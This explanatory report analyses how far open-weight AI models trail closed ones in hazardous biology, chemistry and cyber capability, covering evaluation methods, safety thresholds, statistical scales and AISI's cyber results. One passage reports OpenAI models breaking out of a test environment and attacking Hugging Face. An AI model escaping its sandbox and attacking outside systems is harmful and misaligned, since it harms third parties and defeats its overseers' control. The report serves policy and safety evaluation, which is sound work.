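# How far open-weight AI models trail closed models in biology, chemistry and cyber capability

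## Open weights, closed models and tests of dangerous capability

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through interfaces its developer controls, such as a chat website or a paid API. The gap between the two has become small on tests of ordinary abilities. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, with the weights to follow. Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the model ranked third at the time on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several general benchmarks.

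Some abilities that make a model useful to a virologist, a chemist or a network engineer would also be useful to somebody planning large-scale harm. General scores do not establish how far open-weight models trail closed ones in these abilities, and a result in one hazardous field does not establish the gap in another. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the cyber abilities of advanced models since 2023, warns in its comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that its cyber results support no inference about other capabilities.

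### What a release of weights permits

Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stored in a file, and they hold what a model has learned. The larger of the two models that OpenAI released in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 gibibytes, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller model runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. Larger models need more hardware, which users can rent.

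Open-weight models are less open than open-source models because a developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data and source code, as The Indian Express explained in *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. The weights are enough for most users. They can run the model without sending data to the developer, train it further for a special purpose, and keep using the same version, because no provider can change or retire their copy.

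That last benefit is also the source of the risk. The developer of a closed model who discovers misuse can ban the account, patch the safeguard or withdraw the model. Once the weights are released, the developer can do this only for the copies it hosts, and other people may already have shared theirs. AISI calls the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible when such a model has dangerous capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card for its own open-weight release that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm, and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

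As of late 2026 the leading open-weight developers are mostly Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). The closed models they are usually compared with are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, lists OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind among the firms that offer open-weight models, although OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed.

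### Three hazard domains and four kinds of test

Biology, chemistry and cyber are the domains in which developers and governments most often test for help with mass harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, defines the scale of that harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. All three domains are dual-use, meaning that the same skills can be used to develop vaccines or poison people, and to protect computer systems or break into them.

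OpenAI treats biology and chemistry as a single category but prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. It uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A developer's finding about "biological and chemical" capability can therefore rest largely on biology, so it is not a reliable measure of chemical capability.

Evaluators use four kinds of test, which differ considerably in cost and in how closely they resemble the misuse people worry about.

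**Knowledge questions** have fixed answers that a computer can mark. A harmless example is "Which part of a cell produces most of its usable energy?" Real tests ask more specialised questions of the same form. They cost little to run, and an evaluator can quickly put the same set to an open and a closed model, so many of the available comparisons use them. A high score cannot show that a model's answers would help anyone more than a textbook or search engine would. And once two models both answer nearly everything correctly, the test can no longer measure any remaining difference between them.

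**Practical troubleshooting** tests measure whether a model can work out why something has gone wrong. Suppose a school class is growing baker's yeast in sugar water, and one flask has stopped bubbling while the others carry on. The model gets the temperature, the age of the yeast and the class's notes, and has to say what probably happened and what to check first. People usually learn this skill more from practice than from reading, so a good score is more worrying than a good score on a test of facts. OpenAI's biological tests include troubleshooting laboratory processes. But someone who knew which details mattered has already written the question, and the test cannot show whether a beginner would notice the fault, describe it usefully, or have the manual skill to fix it.

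**Autonomous tasks** require the model to act through software tools, and they are most developed in cyber. A simple task might ask the model to recover a phrase hidden inside a practice program. AISI has a suite of such narrow tasks, ranging in difficulty from what a technically minded non-specialist could manage to work for experts with ten or more years' experience. It also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model attempts a multi-step attack from the first point of entry onwards. These are the closest tests to real operations, but AISI's ranges currently lack much of what makes real operations hard, including active defenders, defensive tooling and any penalty for setting off an alert. When a model stalls partway, one cannot tell from the record whether it lacked the cyber skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

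**Trials with human participants** measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model's help than with other resources. Researchers might randomly assign volunteers to use either a model or only the internet, then ask them all to grow a harmless bacterium and chart its growth. These are the only tests that show what people manage to do with the help. They are also the slowest, so the model may be out of date by the time the results appear, and trials with small groups can easily miss a modest effect. The task has to be a safe substitute for a dangerous one, and the volunteers are not determined attackers. Measuring the gap between an open and a closed model would require a separate group for each.

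Which of these tests are run depends largely on cost. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and keeps "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and outside expert assessments, for cases where it wants more evidence. Most published figures on the gap between open and closed models probably come from the cheaper tests.

### What a model can do and what it will do

A model may fail a test because it does not know how to do the task, or because its developer trained it to decline. Only the first is a limit on capability, but a test that counts refusals as failures gives both kinds of model the same score.

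The distinction matters most for open weights, because people who hold the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. In AISI's cyber tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works from its finished form), and AISI got past the refusals by trying a few more times. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the whole effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget and sometimes extra training. OpenAI's framework calls for the highest-capability settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If the company plans to release the weights, testers should also consider fine-tuning the model, since outsiders will be able to. Even then, OpenAI regards the result as a lower bound on what later users might extract.

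Fully eliciting a closed model's capabilities means switching off its safeguards. If they stayed on, open-weight models would appear to have caught up whenever the closed model refused to answer. Evaluators also want to know what today's best closed models can do without safeguards, partly because open-weight models may later be able to do the same without those protections.

The protections on closed models are substantial. In October 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of protection for its more capable models, according to the public log of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026): checks on who gets access, automatic screening of prompts and answers in real time, slower analysis of completed exchanges, and a procedure for finding and blocking new ways around the other three. All four depend on the company's control over access to the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*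 (2026), published in November, describes monitoring in most of the settings where people use its most advanced models. Some closed models are not released to the general public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

A closed model's score describes the help that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, a vetted customer, or someone who defeats the safeguards could get from it. An anonymous member of the public may get much less. An open-weight model's score, if testers elicited its capabilities thoroughly, is close to what anyone with the hardware can get. The gap in help available to the public can therefore be smaller than the gap in scores, and on some tasks an open-weight model can give the public more help than a closed one.

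In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards to measure how capable the models were. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, the guardrails blocked them, because the real attack commands in the evidence looked like an attempt to mount an attack. The staff instead ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days. Uren uses the episode to argue against banning open-weight models. It is a single case, and the users were defenders, but the guardrails did not distinguish them from attackers. This suggests that an attacker with the same material would also have found the open-weight model more useful.

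### Capability thresholds

Developers also measure models against capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in a developer's safety framework, at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. When OpenAI announced its current scheme, it summarized its two thresholds as High, for capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for capability that could open unprecedented ones. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. The wording of CB-1 below follows *CB Threat Models*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's policy, and that of CB-2 follows ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company documents.

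| Threshold | Domain | What the model would have to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Biology and chemistry | Give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Biology and chemistry | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage |
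| OpenAI Critical | Biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Biology and chemistry | Stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon |
| OpenAI High | Cyber | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of flaws that matter in practice |
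| OpenAI Critical | Cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |

The two companies' lower thresholds for biology and chemistry are similar, since both concern a person with modest training and a known weapon. The definitions change over time, however. Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026 so that it concerns replacing the world's best specialists, where the earlier version concerned assisting expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording sounds like a higher bar, so a finding that a model falls below CB-2 may not mean quite the same before and after that date. OpenAI's definitions date from April 2025, and the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI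 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Closed models have begun to pass these thresholds. *CB Threat Models* records that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026, had probably passed CB-1. In September, OpenAI rated a model Critical in cyber for the first time, in *Path to Astra*. In 2025, OpenAI had judged the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to be below High, even after OpenAI staff had tried to train it for harm.

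An open-weight model could trail the best closed model by a wide margin and still be above OpenAI's High capability threshold, in which case the margin would be little comfort. Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold is also partly a matter of judgement, since OpenAI weighs test scores together with other evidence. Open releases can also affect how closed developers apply their own rules. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the other developer.

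### Why the size of the gap matters

AISI values the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. AISI estimates this window at four to seven months in cyber. On this view, a wider gap is better, and defenders have reason to work faster if it shrinks.

Many technology companies base their case for open weights on defenders' need for tools. On 24 July 2026, while Washington was considering tighter controls on advanced AI, Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter whose first signatories included Nvidia, Meta and Palantir. Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend and Anthropic did not. By 3 August more than 270 organisations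 had signed. The signatories concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable capability, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. If that is right, a wide gap between open and closed models also harms defenders who depend on open-weight models, because it leaves them with weaker tools. The Hugging Face episode, which became public the same month as the letter, fits this argument well.

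Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a company statement. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and agreed with much of the letter, but he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he fears that a sufficiently capable model could speed up an attack while defence would still take years even in the best case, as it did with the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. To settle the matter, he wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Both sides have money at stake, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell the chips, hosting and applications that open-weight models make more valuable.

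The disagreement depends largely on how quickly a defence can be put in place, which differs by domain. A few months may be enough to repair a software flaw and distribute the fix, if the people responsible act on it, but not to develop a vaccine and get it to a population. The same lag would therefore provide much less safety in biology than in cyber.

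## Score gaps, time lags and the choice of comparator

People who ask how far open-weight models trail closed ones may want any of three numbers. A score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same test at the same date. A time lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of the first open-weight model that performs as well. Distance to a threshold is how far a single model's ability falls short of a level set beforehand, such as OpenAI's High threshold.

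An open-weight model can be close to closed models on one of these measures and far behind on another. Suppose the best closed model scores 52 in May and its successor scores 70 in June. An open-weight model that scores 52 in July is two months and 18 points behind. If the best closed score instead rises from 50 one January to 52 the next, an open-weight model that scores 50 in the second January is twelve months behind, but only 2 points. If the threshold is 60, the two open-weight models are almost equally far from it, at 8 and 10 points.

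Real models show the same pattern less starkly. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's open-weight Ergo scored 323, which a closed model had first reached 177 days earlier. Ergo's time lag was almost twice Kimi's, but its score gap was only about 45% larger (45 points against 31).

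A lag also grows as time passes without a better open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later, with no better open-weight model available, it was 93 days behind. Most of the lags Raschka lists are measured at the open-weight model's release: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo. Comparing one of these with another model's lag "as of today" would be a mistake. All of these lags start from the public release of a closed model, so they leave out any time when a company had the same ability in private.

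### What a lag leaves out

A lag measures how long open-weight developers took to match an earlier closed model. Nobody can infer from it how long they will take to match today's best closed model. In the first example above, the two-month lag is for the closed model that scored 52. Matching the model that scored 70 might take three months or two years. An average of past lags has the same limit, because it can't include the final length of a gap that is still open.

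In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal project with public code, matched Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a closed model that had reached the same score of about 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag does not measure the 9-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5, as the page notes.

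If closed models improve faster than they used to, the lag in months can shrink without the score gap shrinking. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, the commentator Zvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind the best closed models, and at least four. He added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". His figure is a judgement from early use and public benchmarks, not a measurement, but he is right to distinguish the number of months from the progress made in them.

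Defenders want to know the forward-looking lag, which is the time until anyone can download a model with the abilities of today's best closed models. Past lags are the best available evidence for it, but they are weaker evidence when the latest closed model is an unusually large advance, which is also when defenders most want an estimate.

### The CAISI scale

Score gaps in percentage points can mislead because equal gaps can reflect very different reductions in failures. A rise from 50% to 59% removes less than a fifth of the remaining failures, while a rise from 90% to 99%, also 9 points, removes nine tenths of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, uses a scale that accounts for this.

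CAISI (2026) took the idea from item response theory, a family of statistical methods that psychologists developed for exams. When students answer questions of unequal difficulty, the method estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of marks. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the probability of success, p, depends only on the difference between them:

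p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Dividing model A's odds by model B's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θA − θB). If the assumption holds, one number therefore describes the gap between the two models on every task. Because the method also estimates difficulty, models do not all have to attempt the same tasks.

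CAISI then stretches the ability scale into convenient units. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, as CAISI explains in its work on Kimi K3. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro describes the scale as 200 points for three times the odds, which is the same thing after rounding, since the square root of ten is about 3.16. In general:

gap in points = 400 × log₁₀ (odds for A ÷ odds for B)

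Odds are easy to confuse with probabilities. Multiplying the odds of success by ten raises a model's success rate from 1% to about 9%, from 50% to about 91%, or from 90% to about 99%. The Decoder's news report *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task. That is impossible for any task the weaker model already solves more than 10% of the time, because the probability would exceed 100%.

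The same report has a pair of scores that make a convenient example. On ExploitBench, a test of skill in developing software exploits, Kimi K3 averaged about 32% and the leading US models about 76%. If these were success rates, the sum would go as follows:

- Kimi K3's odds would be 0.32 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.47.
- The US models' odds would be 0.76 ÷ 0.24, or about 3.17.
- The ratio is about 6.7, and 400 × log₁₀ 6.7 is about 330 points.

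Strictly, the conversion is invalid because ExploitBench gives partial credit for how far a model gets through the stages of each task. Kimi K3's 32% is therefore its average progress, not the share of tasks it solved. A model that got a third of the way through every task would score about the same as one that finished a third of the tasks, even though it had solved none. The 330-point figure illustrates the arithmetic and does not measure the gap.

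Averaging even true success rates before converting them can mislead. Suppose a weaker model solves an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. A model with ten times the odds on each task would solve them about 99% and 53% of the time, for an average of 76%. Converting these averages gives a gap of about 200 points, although the real gap is 400. The error arises because scores on the easy task have little room to rise. CAISI avoids it by fitting the results task by task.

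Estimates on the scale are still less certain when they rest on little data. CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, whose 41 tasks all test exploit development. It used more tasks, from more areas of cyber, for every other model in the comparison, so it gives Kimi K3 a wider margin of error.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. According to the company's own results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, closed models that were then about two months old. CAISI tested it the same month and reported on 1 May that it performed much like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

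CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in its table, came out the day before V4 Pro.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
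| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All five | Points on the CAISI scale | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, which corresponds to about fourteen times the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, or about three times the odds.

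V4 Pro was at most 7 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four. On the other three it trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points. CAISI describes two of these, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, as held out, meaning developers should not have been able to train on them. The third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult security puzzles that CAISI drew from a university's training platform. A natural explanation is that DeepSeek had prepared its model for well-known tests and that the ability did not fully carry over to unfamiliar ones. But part of the contrast comes from the ceiling on the easier tests. On GPQA-Diamond the two models are only 6 points apart, at 96% and 90%, but those scores correspond to odds of 24 and 9, which would be a gap of about 170 points on CAISI's scale.

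CAISI found a similar discrepancy when it assessed GLM-5.2. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but its own uncontaminated software test placed the model well below the older Opus 4.6.

One reason not to treat the eight-month figure as settled is that CAISI, which measured it, is a US government body. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* argues that CAISI therefore probably has a political agenda, and points out that the gap between American and Chinese models has held roughly steady on the independent Artificial Analysis index, while CAISI's chart appears to show it widening. The article offers no evidence that anybody slanted the tests. CAISI committed to its benchmark suite before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own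 GPQA-Diamond result to check that it was running the model properly. But a suite chosen in advance can still be biased, and outsiders cannot inspect the questions in a non-public test. The steady trend on the Artificial Analysis index is stronger evidence against a widening gap than against the eight-month figure.

The weighting matters more in practice. CAISI gives each domain equal weight and splits that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. Applied to the nine benchmarks in the table, this method gives the single cyber test and the single reasoning test a fifth of the total each, PortBench a tenth, and each mathematics test a fifteenth. V4 Pro did worst on the cyber test, the reasoning test and PortBench, which together make up half of the total. There is a reasonable case for this weighting, since three high-school mathematics contests should not count for more than all of cyber,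 but another equally defensible weighting would give a different lag.

The statistical method also has weaknesses. It assumes that a single ability explains success on every task. V4 Pro fits that assumption badly because it nearly ties with the best model in mathematics but falls far behind in cyber. CAISI calculated the model's cyber score from a subset of the tasks and used the fitted scale to fill in the rest, so that score, the most relevant one here, depends partly on the same assumption. PortBench awards continuous scores, but the method CAISI describes requires each answer to be marked right or wrong. CAISI has promised a fuller account of the method, which may explain how it handled PortBench's scores.

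Two further choices affect what the eight-month lag measures. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent program and a fixed token budget, which caps how much text the model can process per task. This makes the comparison fair, but all the models may be capable of more with a better program or a larger budget. CAISI's trend lines also compare American models with Chinese ones, rather than closed models with open-weight ones. The two comparisons were largely the same in April 2026, because the leading Chinese models had open weights. They would differ if a Chinese company kept its best model closed, or if an American company released the strongest open-weight model.

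### Why Epoch AI finds four months

In the same month, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reported a lag half as long. They found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

For each date, they take the open-weight model with the highest index score so far and look for the latest earlier date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. To test significance, they resample the benchmark results many times and recalculate the index each time. The open-weight model counts as having plausibly caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

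That rule is generous, because an open-weight model can count as caught up even when it is probably worse than the closed one. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. This change in the definition of "as good as" alone removes half of the difference from CAISI's figure.

The time lag also depends on which closed model one counts from. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, which put it between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It came out more than eight months after GPT-5 and five months after Gemini 3 Pro. Closed models improve in jumps, and an open-weight model usually scores between two of them, so any method has to count from either the lower-scoring or the higher-scoring one. CAISI's comparison of V4 Pro with GPT-5 produces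 the longer kind of lag. Raschka counts from the first closed model to match or exceed the open-weight score, which produces the shorter kind.

The two organisations did not measure the same open-weight models either. Epoch's dataset listed V4 Pro without an index score, so its spring estimate is based on other releases. Epoch also averaged over five months, while CAISI's headline figure is for one model.

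The rest of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. Epoch AI gives two reasons its own estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers tune their models more for public benchmarks. Epoch AI's index also includes only models with enough public results, and the leading closed companies sometimes hold back their most capable systems. CAISI's suite partly corrects for the first problem but not the second, since it also compares publicly released models.

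The two findings, four months and eight months, are therefore closer than they look. On general ability, the evidence from spring 2026 supports a lag of about four to eight months, though the lower figure relies on public tests and a lenient definition of a match. It is less clear whether the lag is growing. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points, but that was an average over almost three years, and the 90% interval for the newer score gap, 7 to 11 points, includes the old value. Later figures from Raschka's index put Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro 95 and 64 days behind at release.

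None of these is a measure of hazardous capability. CAISI's five domains include cyber, and its two science tests cover some biology and chemistry, but only as general scientific reasoning and knowledge. Some estimates cover cyber alone. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Both happen to fall inside the general range.

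### Four comparators

The reported size of a gap depends on what the model is compared with. Evaluators and developers use four comparators, and the choice among them can make the same model look harmless or alarming.

All the lags above are measured against the best closed model. This is the right comparison for estimating how much time defenders have, or how much more help is available only through access-controlled models. It is a poor guide to how dangerous open-weight models are, because one can fall further behind the best closed model and still be more dangerous than its predecessor.

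The best existing open-weight model is the comparator to use when asking what a new release lets people do that they could not do before. OpenAI used open-weight comparators when it tested gpt-oss. CAISI used both open-weight and closed comparators when it reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025. It found Kimi K2 Thinking weaker than the closed models GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks that require a model to act by itself. It found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier Chinese open-weight model.

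Even with this comparator, the result depends on the choice of older model and test. On the cyber test Cybench, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored 40.0%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was already available for download, had scored 49.5%. On CVE-Bench, another cyber test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, DeepSeek V3.1 36.7% and gpt-oss 42.2%. Compared with gpt-oss, the stronger of the two older models on both tests, Kimi K2 Thinking added nothing to openly available cyber ability on Cybench and about 8 percentage points on CVE-Bench.

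A fixed threshold, such as OpenAI's High or Anthropic's CB-1, does not depend on any other model. Companies write their thresholds in words, so the distance to a threshold often has no number. Measuring it requires tying the threshold to a score on a particular test, and the result is no more reliable than that test.

Uplift compares people using a model with people who have no AI. It comes closest to measuring what matters, but its baseline changes over time. Volunteers who may use "only the internet" in 2026 can reach AI-written search summaries and free chatbots unless the researchers block these tools. If the baseline group has access to current open-weight models, the trial measures only what the new model adds to them. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry avoids this problem by fixing the baseline at 2021.

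### When every release adds little

Comparison with existing open-weight models supports a common argument for publishing weights. Set out in full, it runs like this:

1. People can already download capable open-weight models, and nobody can recall them.
2. The new model is only slightly more capable than the best of these in the hazard domains.
3. A slightly more capable model gives a malicious user only slightly more help.
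4. The risk that a developer should answer for is the risk its release adds, not the total risk from all open-weight models.
5. So the release adds little risk, and if it has real benefits, the developer may publish.

The argument is strong. A released model cannot be recalled, which is why a dangerous release is so serious, but it also means that withholding an equivalent model protects nobody from the one already in circulation. A developer that refused to publish because of the danger would give up the benefits for research and defence and get almost nothing in return.

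The premise that capable models are already available is plainly true, although a new model can add to the danger without being more capable, for instance by running on cheaper hardware. The premise that the new model is only slightly more capable is less certain. Supporting it requires thorough elicitation, including further training, and a sufficiently sensitive test. On a test with 41 tasks, the standard error for a model that solves half of them is about 8 percentage points, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a difference that matters.

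The least secure inference is that a small gain in capability means only a small gain in help. Some harmful projects have many stages and fail if any one stage fails. If a project has ten independent stages, a model that gets each right 90% of the time completes the project in about 35% of attempts, and one that gets each right 93% of the time completes it in about 48%. A difference of three percentage points per stage becomes a difference of 13 or 14 points for the whole project. If a project has a single bottleneck, a small gain may have an even larger effect, or none if the model improved at something else.

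Even if every premise is true, the argument can lead to an outcome that the people who accept it would not choose. Suppose experts consider open release too dangerous once a model scores 60 on a certain test, and the best open-weight model scores 45. Five developers then publish one model each, and each model scores 3 points above the last, so the fifth scores 60.

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous open-weight model | Total gain since the start | Distance to the threshold |
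|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45 | – | – | 15 |
| First | 48 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Second | 51 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Third | 54 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Fourth | 57 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Fifth | 60 | 3 | 15 | 0 |

Each developer can correctly state that its model adds only 3 points to what anyone could already download. If 3 points were acceptable for the first release, the comparison gives no reason to refuse the fifth. Yet together the five releases have made a model at the danger level permanently available. If one developer had gone from 45 to 60 in a single release, the same comparison would have shown a gain of 15 points, and the release would probably have been refused. Because the test considers only the size of each step, a developer could also get a large advance past it by publishing in instalments.

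The argument that a developer is responsible only for what its release adds fails here because it leaves out the effect on later comparisons. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the next release appears to add less.

CAISI's CVE-Bench results show how such steps accumulate, although the scores are not tied to a danger threshold. The original DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025 scored 26.7%, its May update 36.0%, DeepSeek V3.1 36.7% and Kimi K2 Thinking, from November, 50.5%. The largest single step was about 14 points, but over ten months the score rose by almost 24 points, nearly doubling.

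The usual response is to add a fixed threshold to the comparison. A developer then has to show both that its model adds little to existing ones and that it scores below 60. The first four releases pass, but the fifth fails even though its gain is also only 3 points, so the drift stops at 57. If the test has an error of about 3 points, or if outsiders could add 3 points by further training, it makes sense to stop earlier, at 54. Comparing every release with the best open-weight model on a fixed date would have a similar effect. The gains in the example would then be 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 points, and someone would have to justify the total.

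A fixed threshold can prevent the first crossing only if it stays where it is and all the developers near it hold to it. Companies revise their thresholds, as Anthropic did with CB-2 in May 2026, and a developer with a higher threshold, or none, can publish the fifth model anyway. The comparison with models already released then becomes persuasive again. A sixth model that also scores 60 adds little, so withholding it puts the developer at a disadvantage while reducing risk only slightly. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its own requirements in this situation. A fixed threshold therefore gives much weaker grounds for refusing releases after the first crossing.

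## The gap in cyber capability

Evaluators can run cyber tasks safely on isolated computers and mark them automatically, so they have given open-weight and closed models the same practical tests. The fullest comparison, which AISI published in July 2026, used many short tasks and a few long simulated attacks. The gap was larger on the long attacks.

### Seventy short tasks and a 32-step attack

The short tasks are 70 of the 96 in AISI's suite. AISI left out the other 26 so that it could compare new models with old ones. It estimates that 18 of the tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 need one to three years of experience in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. The tasks cover finding and exploiting software flaws, reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. Each model has five attempts at each task and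 can use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. A model's score is its average success rate.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

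The long attack, called "The Last Ones", takes place on a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. It has 32 steps, from surveying the network to stealing data, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded the average number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models even when it was new.

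| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline lag of four to seven months fits three of these four results. The exception is V4-Pro's performance on the long attack, where the lag must be more than seven months. The headline figure is the lag of GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. Defenders are right to watch the best open-weight model, but they should not assume that every leading one is as close.

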